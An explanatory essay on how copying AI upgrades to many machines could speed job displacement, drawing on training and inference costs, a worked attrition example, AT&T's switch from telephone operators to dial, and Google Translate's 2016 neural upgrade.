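# Copied AI Upgrades and the Speed of Workforce Replacement

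## How copying, step size, training and computing capacity affect replacement

Artificial intelligence (AI) software improves through upgrades, which are new versions that replace or join the old one on the machines that run it. A developer can put the same upgrade on thousands of machines within minutes, whereas each person has to learn a skill separately. When one clerk learns to handle insurance claims, the clerk at the next desk still has to learn how, and if the first clerk resigns, the employer loses that clerk's skill.

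The difference affects displacement, the loss of work by people whose tasks a machine takes over. If every copy of a program improves on the same day, every job the new version can do is in principle exposed that day. How quickly people then lose work depends partly on step size, which is how much more work an upgrade can do than the previous version. The largest imaginable step would go from ordinary software straight to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work people do. The speed also depends on how long the AI takes to learn a particular job and whether anyone has the computers to run it.

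Step size has no agreed unit. AI Impacts, in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, measures a technological jump by the number of years of earlier progress that would have produced the same improvement. For employment, a better measure is the amount of paid work that shifts from people to AI, because a version that scores only slightly higher on tests may add the one skill that AI had lacked to do a whole occupation. Varied work tends to make steps smaller. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025), which is about automating AI research, argues that software takes over a wide range of tasks gradually, and more gradually still where someone must first collect data in the physical world.

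### From a training run to finished work

A modern AI system is built around a model, a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training is the computation that produces those numbers. It takes a great deal of compute, the processing capacity of computer chips, and the developer pays for training once per version. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of that went on the final runs that produced released models, and the rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. The most expensive single run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023, according to a chart by Poleg in *The price of the frontier*. Forethought allows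 about three months to train a leading model, and much less for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples.

Training produces a file that can be duplicated for next to nothing. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the file for its Kimi K3 model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The file takes up 1.56 terabytes, so it would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers selling access to the model on the day of release, and none of them had to repeat the training. However, K3's licence requires larger companies that sell access to models to reach an agreement with Moonshot before using it, and most leading American developers don't publish their best models.

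Before a server can run a copied model, which is called inference, it has to load the file from disk into the memory of its chips. Loading is quick. *FlashNext-RL* (Yao and He, 2026) reports sending about 260 gigabytes of updated weights to six running systems in 15 to 18 seconds. The documentation for Moonshot AI's *Checkpoint-engine* gives about 20 seconds for a model of a trillion parameters across thousands of chips, and the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that starts new deployments of a model in seconds. Specialists built all of these systems on very fast networks, but an ordinary firm could take a hundred times as long as Moonshot and still finish in a little over half an hour.

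The expense at this stage is hardware, and it grows with the number of copies. A copy is one running instance of a model, working on its own job. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a widely used program for running models, K3 barely fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the B200 type. Instead of buying chips, a firm can use rented compute, which is capacity on a cloud company's servers that it pays for by use. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put a B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November, or about $87 an hour for the eight-chip server and $760,000 for a year of continuous use. Smaller models can run on older chips such as the H100, which rented for $2.74 an hour in October, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).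 These prices vary considerably, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of servers at the end of November.

Each copy costs less than $87 an hour, though, because a server runs many at the same time. Language models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. vLLM could deliver at most 370 tokens a second to a single user of K3, using sixteen chips. LMSYS (2026), another group that builds software for running models, set up the same model for heavy traffic and reached 2,808 tokens a second per chip. Yao and He ran up to 672 simultaneous sessions of a smaller model on three eight-chip servers, with each session doing its own programming task. At 224 copies per server and the November price for their B200 chips, each copy would cost about 34 cents an hour. This figure only indicates the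 scale, because a session is not equivalent to a full-time employee and roughly a third of the sessions were waiting for a command to finish at any given moment.

The end customer usually sees none of this and pays by the token. Willison lists K3's price at most providers as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If answering a letter means reading 10,000 tokens of correspondence and records and writing a 1,000-token reply, each letter costs 4.5 cents.

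### Teaching a person and teaching a program

An employer who wants a thousand more clerks has to find a thousand people and teach each of them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) points out that even a freelancer on a small task needs time to learn what the client wants. When an employee leaves, the employer loses some of what it paid for. With software, the original training costs less per copy as the number of copies grows. If that training costs $500 million, it comes to $500,000 per copy for a thousand copies and $500 per copy for a million.

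In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes this reasoning to its extreme. A company that can spread the cost of training over thousands of copies can afford to give its AI far deeper expertise than it could give any one employee, and filling another post then costs only the compute. Patel gave the essay a 25% chance of roughly describing real firms of AGIs, so it is better read as a limiting case than a forecast.

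This picture is weakest on job-specific training, meaning what an AI must learn about one employer's work, rules and records before it can do a job there. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said that a model could easily be taught to do this. The researcher may be right, but the training would cover how one laboratory prepares its slides, and the next small task in that laboratory would need more training. Patel thought at the time that most jobs consist largely of such tasks and that AI had no good way of learning them.

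If that is right, the savings from copying depend heavily on how many people do the same job in the same way. A company with a thousand clerks who follow one rulebook pays to teach the model once, but a thousand small firms with one clerk each, and their own habits, may have to pay a thousand times. Copies also need access to the employer's records and permission to act on them, so their number is a poor measure of what they can accomplish, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions. The same paper warns that copies share their weaknesses. Poor teaching therefore causes mistakes at every desk where the model is used, rather than at the one desk of a badly taught clerk.

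### Ability, capacity and adoption

Forecasts of when AI will replace workers often fail to distinguish three dates. The ability date is when AI can do the task. The capacity date is when someone can run enough copies to do all of it. The adoption date is when employers have put the AI to use in their operations, rather than merely having access to it. Replacement can't happen until the latest of the three. If AI could do a job in 2028 and employers were ready for it in 2030, but there weren't enough chips to run the copies until 2031, replacement would have to wait until 2031, even if employers reorganised their offices sooner.

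*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) distinguishes AI's ability from computing capacity. AI can "readily perform" a task if the necessary changes would be profitable and organisations that prioritised them could make them within a year. It can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough compute to replace everyone who does it. Davidson's simulation gave a median of about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily automate all of them.

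The simulation tracks the compute available for running AI but leaves out the lag between developing a system and deploying it, so its median of three years is not a forecast of how fast AI will replace office workers. When Davidson adjusted the results by eye for such lags, and for sudden advances the model could not represent, the median stayed at three years, but the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile widened from 0.8–12.5 years to 0.3–20 years.

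People disagree about how much the adoption date matters. Dwarkesh Patel calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for AI that cannot yet do the work. He argues that companies take on new people all the time, and that a real AGI would be easier to take on than a person. It could read the firm's messages and files in minutes, and an employer who had vetted one copy could start another, whereas every human applicant is a new risk. This argument is persuasive for AGI but less so for anything short of it, because an employer has to rearrange work around whatever the software still can't do, and that takes time even when the software is good. After that, the next upgrade can arrive through the same connection to the same supplier, so a firm may take years to adopt its first upgrade but only an afternoon to adopt its fifth.

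### A thousand clerks

An invented example shows why step size matters. A firm employs 1,000 clerks. Each year, 15% of those employed at the start of the year quit, and demand for the firm's work stays fixed. At the end of every year for ten years, an upgrade removes the work of 100 clerks. The firm prefers attrition, which means not replacing people who leave, and lays people off only when too few have quit.

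| Year | Clerks at start | Quits | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 150 | hires 50 |
| 2 | 900 | 135 | hires 35 |
| 3 | 800 | 120 | hires 20 |
| 4 | 700 | 105 | hires 5 |
| 5 | 600 | 90 | lays off 10 |
| 6 | 500 | 75 | lays off 25 |
| 7 | 400 | 60 | lays off 40 |
| 8 | 300 | 45 | lays off 55 |
| 9 | 200 | 30 | lays off 70 |
| 10 | 100 | 15 | lays off 85 |

In the table, the firm lays off nobody for the first four years and is still hiring during that time. Over the decade it lays off 285 people. An upgrade forces layoffs when the share of remaining jobs it removes is larger than the share of people who quit. A hundred jobs is a tenth of the workforce in year one and all of it in year ten, so the same upgrade gets harder to absorb through quitting as the workforce shrinks. Layoffs begin when the workforce falls below about 667 clerks.

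Suppose instead that no upgrade arrives until the end of year ten, when the firm immediately adopts one that can do all the clerks' work. All 1,000 clerks lose their jobs at once. Until then the firm needs every clerk, so it replaces the 150 who quit each year, including the last. The gradual path removes 4,500 clerk-years of work over the decade, while the sudden path removes none before the final day, yet the gradual path leads to fewer than a third as many layoffs.

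People also lose out under attrition, but they are harder to count than dismissed workers because they were never hired. The firm on the gradual path hires 110 people in ten years, 1,390 fewer than the 1,500 it would otherwise have hired.

The 15% is cautious for the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual average quits rates by industry and region, not seasonally adjusted* shows quits averaging 2.0% of employment a month in 2025, or about 24% over a year, although some of those are several people quitting the same job in turn. With 24% in the example, layoffs would begin only in year seven and total 160. But people tend to quit when they have a better job to go to. The monthly rate was 2.8% in 2022, and if the same upgrade reached every employer of clerks at once, fewer clerks would quit when their employers most needed them to.

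The example also assumes that tasks divide cleanly, so that removing a tenth of the work removes a tenth of the jobs. In reality, each clerk might keep the job and stop doing the dullest tenth of it. The example further assumes that no new jobs appear and that copies are available as soon as the firm wants them. Fixed demand is also a strong assumption. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* mentions the Jevons paradox, in which a cheaper process leads people to buy so much more of its product that total spending rises. The economist Pascual Restrepo has a formal model of sudden and gradual automation that does not depend on a single hypothetical office.

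Small steps protect the clerks from layoffs only if the steps are also spread out over time. If the same ten upgrades all came within one year, at most 150 clerks would quit in that time, leaving at least 850 to be laid off.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models this problem for a whole economy, varying the speed of automation while holding its eventual amount fixed. Displaced workers in the model need retraining, but only a limited number can retrain at once. When adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. When it takes 4.4 years, 26% leave, because retraining queues lengthen and so many people move into new work at the same time that their wages dip. The 8% is a benchmark taken from data on displaced workers, while the 26% is a simulation result, so the direction of the change is more trustworthy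 than the exact number.

In that model, the decline is smooth across the economy even if individual firms switch abruptly, because they switch at different times. Copying could make the decline less smooth, because when one upgrade reaches every customer of an AI company in the same week, firms that would have automated in different years can do so in the same year.

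## AT&T's telephone operators: automation that had to be installed city by city

AT&T, the dominant US telephone company for most of the twentieth century, replaced its operators with machines that could not simply be copied. Each telephone exchange, the office where the lines from a town or neighbourhood met, needed its own switching equipment, which people had to build, deliver and wire in. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical switching system in 1889, reportedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and diverting Strowger's calls. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. It converted over half of the US network between 1920 and 1940, and converted the last exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in June 1978.

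### From switchboard to dial

Before callers could dial numbers themselves, picking up the telephone turned on a light at a switchboard. An operator at the "A" board asked whom the caller wanted. She could sometimes connect the call herself, but usually passed it to an operator at the "B" board, who rang the number and completed the connection. At busy times an "A" operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a "B" operator 800 to 1,000. The "A" operator also timed calls and wrote billing tickets. By the early 1920s AT&T was the largest US employer, and operators made up about half its workforce.

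Dial telephones let callers connect their own local calls. Each turn of the dial sent an electrical signal to the exchange, where a series of selectors moved to join the two lines. Operators still handled long-distance calls, inquiries and emergencies, but AT&T's engineers expected exchanges in large cities to need 70–80% fewer operators.

Preparing an exchange took two to three years. The local telephone company had to get regulators' approval, install the equipment, hand out new telephones, renumber its subscribers and print new directories. Then, usually at midnight on a Saturday, when few people were calling, technicians took a few minutes to cut the wires to the old switchboard and connect them to the machines. In places with up to 100,000 people, the company typically switched everyone on the same night. Larger cities changed one exchange at a time, over years or decades.

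Nationally, automation was so gradual that it did not reduce the number of operators for a long time. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, yet the telephone industry employed about 135,000 operators in 1920, 182,000 in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940. According to ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article in an online encyclopedia of engineering history, the number at AT&T peaked at more than 350,000 in the late 1940s. The network was growing fast enough to create operator jobs in some places while machines removed them in others.

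### Why it took AT&T so long

AT&T had plenty of money, made its own equipment and was testing automatic switching in the early 1900s. Adoption was slow partly because the machines weren't good enough. Early trials found no real savings or improvement in service, and AT&T's engineers didn't begin recommending the technology for large cities until around 1917. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) give two reasons why it took so long to spread in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

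Operators were tied into nearly every other part of the business. AT&T had designed its telephones, directories, bills and prices on the assumption that a person would connect each call. In a city with several exchanges, callers asked for an exchange by name and then gave a four-digit number, but they couldn't dial a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. It also had to teach the public to dial, find new ways to monitor calls and handle emergencies, and rework its accounts, because it was now spending on equipment instead of wages.

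Feigenbaum and Gross use a small model to show how these connections can make automation unprofitable. A firm has several activities, such as billing and maintenance, and one shared task, such as switching calls, forms part of them all. In simplified form:

- If people do everything, each activity costs 1 − β, where β is the saving from using the same kind of method for the shared task and the rest of the activity.
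- If a machine does only the shared task, it saves α/2, but the firm loses β because the methods no longer match. The activity costs 1 − α/2.
- If machines do everything, the activity costs 1 − α − β, but the firm has to buy machines for every activity.

Suppose α is 0.2 and β is 0.15. Each activity then costs 0.85 by hand, 0.90 with a machine for the shared task alone and 0.65 with machines throughout. Unless the firm was ready to change everything else too, it would be right to refuse a machine that switches calls more cheaply than a person. The model explains how a sensible firm could wait, but it doesn't measure how large β was at AT&T. Census records fit this explanation, since telephone companies employed fewer operators but more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers after their cities switched.

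The other reason is that the machines were worth their cost only in larger markets. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about 500,000 for a town with 1,000 telephones and just over a billion for a city with 45,000. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual switching rises with the number of possible connections. On that assumption, a machine that makes each connection cheaper saves about a hundred times as much in a market ten times the size. This probably overstates the difference, because operators handled only the calls people made, not every possible connection. But a call in a big city passed through more operators, and each of them had more switchboard positions to learn.

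The order in which cities switched fits this explanation well. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of the rest. Over 40% of Americans still lived in rural areas, so AT&T had many small exchanges left to convert. Santa Catalina, for example, had only about 2,000 residents when it switched. The Depression and a wartime copper shortage also slowed the work, but neither lasted long enough to explain a delay of decades.

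Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that AT&T's position as a regulated monopoly explains its slow automation. They argue that regulators, by limiting its return on capital, gave it a reason to spend more on equipment, which it could then cite when asking for higher charges. They also point out that automation took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. Both of those services were state-run, however, so the comparison can't settle whether competition would have made AT&T move faster.

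### What happened to the operators

AT&T's regional companies chose their own dates, so similar cities often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, did not switch until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the machines from other changes affecting working women. They dated the changeovers from company records and newspapers, then used census data from 1910 to 1940 to compare 261 cities that switched by 1940 with nearly 2,600 that did not. All of these cities had populations of 100,000 or less in 1920.

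Following individual operators was harder because most women changed their surnames when they married. The economists therefore used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch, where users had linked their relatives' census records. They traced about 27,500 operators from one census to the next and compared them with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods.

After a city switched to automation, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators immediately fell by 50–80%. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021), an earlier summary of the research, gave the same range. It also mentioned operators who moved to private switchboards at other firms, but such moves accounted for very little of the adjustment in the published estimates.

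Attrition could absorb much of this loss, because operator turnover was up to 40% a year, according to AT&T's internal memos. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring permanent staff two years before its changeover would have kept only 36% of its original operators, a little more than the 20–30% that engineers expected it to need afterwards. Temporary staff could fill the gap, and telephone companies did use them in the final months. The firm with a thousand clerks in the earlier example could not reduce its staff this way, because it had no warning of the upgrade that replaced them all.

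Turnover helped less with the women who had made a career of the job. Ten years later, operators from cities that had switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators, a drop of roughly a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job. Among operators of all ages who were still working, the changeover raised the chance of being in a lower-paying occupation by about 10 points. That last figure is based on each occupation's typical pay, so it misses anyone who stayed in the same occupation for less money.

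Women who reached working age later did better. Feigenbaum and Gross found no fall in employment among young, white, American-born women after the machines arrived. Their central estimate is a rise of 0.03 percentage points, plus or minus about 0.8 points. The lost operator jobs equaled only about 0.7% of all women in this group, employed or not, so the data can't firmly rule out a fall in employment as large as the entire loss of operator jobs.

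Growth in other occupations supports the finding. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 points and the share in typing and secretarial work by 0.5. Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed secretaries before. The youngest women more often ended up in restaurant work, which paid less than operating a switchboard. The recovery also depended on employers' demand for workers. In the cities that suffered most in the early Depression, employment did fall after the changeover.

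### What copying would speed up

The telephone exchange in Lawrence switched to machines in a single night, while the country as a whole took nearly 59 years. AT&T kept improving the equipment during that time, but operators in a given city felt none of the improvements until their own exchange switched, and then felt them all at once. The size of the change that workers feel therefore depends on how a company rolls out a technology as well as on how quickly engineers improve it.

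AT&T had to manufacture switching equipment for each exchange and send technicians to install it. Small towns waited a long time because each had to justify buying its own machine. Google, by contrast, delivered its 2016 Translate upgrade to everyone at once. AI still needs chips, but a rented server can process insurance claims one month and answer letters the next, whereas AT&T's switches could only connect calls.

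Even with copying, AT&T would have had to renumber its subscribers, change its billing system, teach the public to dial and persuade a regulator to approve new charges. A firm that gives its claims clerks' work to AI may face similar problems if the clerks also spot fraud, train new staff and tell the accounts department what to pay. Feigenbaum and Gross also draw this connection to AI, citing other economists who argue that it has spread quickly in narrow uses such as fraud detection and slowly in complex ones such as drug discovery. AI that writes software could shorten some of the reorganisation, such as rebuilding a billing system, but a regulator would still have to hold hearings.

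The slow rollout also makes it harder to apply the good news about later generations to AI. The labour study relies on comparing cities that had switched with cities that had not, so it measures what happens when one occupation, with about 2% of young women's jobs, disappears from one city at a time. Some of the older operators moved away from cities that had switched. Moving would have helped them much less if one upgrade had reached every city in the same week. If that upgrade could also type, it would have threatened the secretarial jobs that the next generation took instead.

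## Google Translate in 2016: one large improvement delivered to everyone

Unlike AT&T's telephone switches, the free service Google Translate runs on Google's own servers, so the company could replace the software there without users having to install anything. Google switched eight languages to a new translation method on 15 November 2016, according to Android Authority's *Google Translate rolls out better text translations in eight languages* (2016). Translation quality jumped, but US figures on translators' jobs and pay show no similarly abrupt change that year.

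### From phrases to whole sentences

When Google Translate launched in 2006, it used a method called phrase-based translation. The software split a sentence into words and short phrases, translated them largely independently using statistics from existing translations, and combined the results. This easily went wrong when the meaning of one word depended on another at the far end of the sentence.

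The new method used a neural network, a kind of model that learns from examples, and processed the whole sentence before translating any of it. *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale* (Le and Schuster, 2016) describes an encoder that turns the original words into lists of numbers representing their meaning, and a decoder that produces the translation one word at a time. For each word, a mechanism called attention gives the most weight to the relevant parts of the original.

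Neural translation had been too slow for a service of this size. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) report in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that training a basic English–French model on a public collection of 36 million sentence pairs took about six days on 96 Nvidia K80 chips. Google's own collections were 100 to 1,000 times as large, and it trained on them for longer. It also needed enough compute to run the finished models for millions of people, so it used less precise arithmetic and its own specialised chips.

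By late September, Google was using the network for every Chinese-to-English translation in its apps and on its website, about 18 million a day. The November launch covered translation between English and French, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. Those languages accounted for more than 35% of all queries, according to Google's launch announcement, *Found in translation*. Businesses could rent the same system through Google's cloud service from that day. The rest of the 103 languages followed in stages, so at first the improvement reached only people who used one of the eight.

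### How large the jump was

Google said at the launch that this one step improved the service more than the previous ten years combined, which would make it a jump of more than ten years by AI Impacts' measure. The announcement included no figures to support the comparison, but Wu and colleagues published ratings by people fluent in both languages. The raters scored 500 sentences for each language pair from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect), and the score for human translations never reached 6.

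| Translation | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Share of gap closed (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |

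Wu and colleagues describe this as a reduction of about 60% in translation errors. They base that figure on quality scores rather than a count of mistakes, and it means that the new software closed about 60% of the gap between the old software's score and the human score. On the six-point scale, the gains were 0.3 to 0.6 points.

The test was also easier than a translator's job. The sentences came from Wikipedia and news websites, and raters judged each one on its own. Le and Schuster warned that the system still dropped words, mistranslated names and rare terms, and translated sentences without considering the rest of the paragraph. A tourist can tolerate these errors, but a law firm can't accept a contract in which the software translates the same term differently on page 2 and page 9.

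Researchers had approached this level more gradually than users could see. BLEU, a common automatic measure, scores a translation by its similarity to human translations. On a public English–French test, the best phrase-based system scored 37.0. Google's neural model scored 38.95, slightly below the 39.2 that another team's neural system had already reached with help from a separate word-matching program. Users of Google Translate got none of this progress until Google switched methods.

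Google Translate had another large improvement by 2020. *Recent Advances in Google Translate* (Caswell and Liang, 2020) reports an average gain of 5 BLEU points across more than 100 languages, and 7 points for the 50 languages with the least training data. Caswell and Liang call the improvement comparable to the one in 2016, but it came from combining several advances, including cleaner data and a different encoder. Four years between large improvements is slow compared with today's coding tools, whose developers release upgrades every few months.

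### Fewer new jobs where people used Google Translate more

The best-known study of Google Translate's effect on translators starts well before the neural switch. Llanos-Paredes and Frey, economic historians at Oxford, compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after Google released Translate as a phone app in 2010. They found that translator employment did worse where people used the service more. They also found less demand for all five foreign languages they examined: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German.

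Simply comparing places could mislead, because a city with many immigrants might have both more people using Google Translate and more work for interpreters, which would hide any harm from the software. The economists therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that changes how much people use Google Translate but should not affect translators' jobs in any other way. They still found a negative effect when they looked only at the differences in use that this variable explains, which let them set aside many other local causes. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

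Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), a set of notes on the research, gives the main estimate as 0.7 percentage points less growth in translator employment for each 1% increase in the use of machine translation. Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) gives 0.71. In an essay for the Convoco foundation, Frey puts the total loss at about 28,000 translator jobs that would otherwise have appeared between 2010 and 2023. The official count for 2023 was 78,300 interpreters and translators, according to the trade publication Slator. Adding the missing jobs would bring that to about 106,000, so the loss is roughly a quarter of that larger total. The comparison is rough because the study and the official count use different surveys.

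These are mostly people whom nobody hired, like the missing recruits in the example of the thousand clerks. Similarly, Frey reports markedly fewer job postings for skills in each of the five languages in areas that used machine translation heavily, with smaller declines in IT and engineering.

The total of 28,000 is somewhat uncertain. The study measures use by how much people in each area searched for Google Translate, and a search is only a rough sign that someone used it in place of a translator. Translators can also work for customers anywhere, so if a company in Chicago stops paying a freelancer in Tucson, the job disappears from a place where use of the software may not have changed. Comparing places also misses any loss that affects all of them equally.

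More importantly for step size, the study can't show how many jobs disappeared because of the 2016 jump in quality. It measures the effect of using Google Translate from 2010 onwards, including six years of the phrase-based version. Its estimate therefore combines the effects of easier access to translation, which came with the app, and better translations, which came later with the neural network.

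### Looking for a break in 2016 and after 2022

*AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, a study from the business school INSEAD, does isolate the jump. Google upgraded languages at different times, so the researchers could compare language pairs before and after their upgrade, much as Feigenbaum and Gross did with cities. They used 2016 and 2017 transactions from a large online freelance marketplace. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) puts the resulting fall in the number of regular translation jobs at 13–20%. *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* reports no detectable effect on transcreation, the work of adapting something like an advertising slogan to another culture.

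So the upgrade quickly took paid work from people. But one would expect to see this first in freelance marketplaces, where a customer can stop posting small jobs without dismissing anyone or reorganising an office.

The break is much harder to find in national figures. *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a 2026 *Financial Times* newsletter, finds that growth in the number of US interpreters and translators slowed to a crawl around 2010. Their pay relative to the economy-wide average peaked at about the same time. Both changes came about six years before the neural switch. Michigan Public (2024) reports that these jobs grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, which seems inconsistent with a near-standstill from 2010 unless the figures count different people or most of the growth came early. Neither source reports a collapse in jobs after 2016. Marques (2023), in *How AI Affected Translation and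 Language Professionals*, reports that employers' advertisements for these jobs increased in most of the ten countries in an OECD study covering 2015 to 2019.

Translators fared worse after general language models spread. In the two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the number of new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50%, according to the FT. The INSEAD researchers found that ChatGPT reduced freelance work by substantially more than Google's 2016 upgrade had, and that this time transcreation work fell too. The share of US employees who work as interpreters or translators has fallen almost 20% from its peak. But the FT dates the marked fall in their numbers to the last five years, so some of it probably came before ChatGPT.

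Official figures are less dramatic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 75,300 jobs in 2024, 3,000 fewer than a year earlier. The self-employed share fell from 32% to 27%, which implies about 4,700 fewer self-employed people and slightly more employees. One year's change may be partly noise, but freelancers have less protection than employees, so it would not be surprising if they lost work first. The Bureau expects the total to grow by 2% between 2024 and 2034. It had forecast strong growth based on 2016 figures, as Slator reported at the time.

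The median interpreter or translator earned $59,440 in May 2024, about 20% more than the median US worker. But the FT says that typical pay in the occupation has fallen below the average for the whole economy for the first time. Both can be true, because a small number of very high earners pull the economy-wide average well above the median. The Bureau's pay figures also leave out the self-employed.

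All these official figures combine translators, who work with text, and interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. Google's 2016 upgrade did little to replace sign language interpreters in hospitals. A sharp fall among translators could look mild in the total, so the lack of a visible break in 2016 is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Paying translators to check the machine

Most of the text that Google Translate handles would never have gone to a human translator. The service now translates about a trillion words a month, according to Colliander (2026), in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*. At 2,500 words a day and 20 working days a month per person, that volume would take 20 million full-time translators. Very few of the people who use the app to translate a menu or a cousin's message would otherwise have hired a translator.

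Where customers did pay for translation, translators were still needed because the software made mistakes. Agencies began translating texts with the software and paying a translator to correct the result, which the industry calls post-editing. Suppose a document takes ten hours to translate from scratch and six hours to correct. The software has removed 40% of the work, but the agency still needs a translator for every document. If a better version cuts the correction to five hours, it removes another 10% of the original work. If the next version is good enough for the customer to skip the check, the remaining five hours disappear at once, even if the improvement in quality was tiny.

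An improvement in quality can therefore differ greatly in size from its effect on employment. The 2016 upgrade was large on the raters' scale, but many documents still needed a person to check them. Customers also have different standards for what needs checking. An online shop may publish unchecked product descriptions years before a publisher would print an unchecked novel, so even an upgrade that reaches all customers on the same day can remove work gradually.

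In China's translation industry, about 40% of tasks go through post-editing and nearly 30% involve no human, according to the industry's 2026 report. The figures are cited by 樊 (2026) in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？*, a Chinese newspaper article on whether AI is taking translators' jobs. The industry's output fell in 2025, though the statistics leave out translation by technology companies. The number of people working in translation is still growing, by 0.9% a year.

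Cheaper translation also creates more demand. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported in 2023 that a machine draft checked by a human cost about 40% less than ordinary translation, and that customers responded by having more translated. In the example above, customers would need to order two-thirds more documents to keep translators as busy as before. According to Frey, US industry revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, or about 10% in nine years, which is less than inflation unless the figures are already adjusted for it. The number of words translated probably grew faster than revenue, since the price per word was falling.

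Much of the effect on translators was lower pay rates. Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, told the FT that one large agency paid $5 per minute of video for translation from scratch and $1.50 for post-editing. A translator would have to work more than three times as fast to earn the same from post-editing. Another translator said that agencies for legal, financial and academic texts had cut their rates per word by about half. Checking a machine translation properly isn't necessarily quicker than translating from scratch. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese, called it "two or three times harder than pure translation work", because the translator has to question every sentence in both languages.

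These are individual accounts, and people who resent a change may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But they show how a job can still appear in the statistics while becoming much worse. Many experienced translators told the FT that they refuse post-editing work, and less experienced people are taking it instead.

Post-editing may not last. The FT reports that more companies are starting to publish machine translations without a human check because they are satisfied with the quality. But Colliander reports that experts warn that the more natural a machine translation sounds, the harder it is to find the mistakes that matter. A company could stop paying for checks because it no longer notices the errors, and translators would lose the work before the software could do it properly.

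## Customer service: training an AI worker once and using it everywhere

Google's translation software needed almost no information about its users. An AI that answers a company's customers needs more job-specific training, which has to cover the company's products, its refund rules and when to pass an angry customer to a person. But the company has to do this training only once, because every copy of the AI shares it.

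### Dividing the cost of training

In his essay on fully automated firms, Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google with a million AI engineers, each as good as Jeff Dean or Noam Shazeer, two of its most admired programmers. Google could also copy whole teams that work well together and replace all 30,000 of its middle managers with copies of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A central "mega-Sundar" would absorb whatever the copies learned.

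The earlier calculation divided training costs among copies but left out the cost of running them. If training costs F dollars, a firm runs N copies and each copy costs c dollars a year to run, the first-year cost per copy is F/N + c. Suppose a company can spend $2 million training an AI to do customer service, or $20 million training it far more thoroughly. The table assumes a running cost of $3,000 a year, about the cost of running a copy day and night at the earlier rough figure of 34 cents an hour.

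| Copies | Cost per copy with $2 million of training | Cost per copy with $20 million of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $203,000 | $2,003,000 |
| 100 | $23,000 | $203,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,000 | $23,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,200 | $5,000 |

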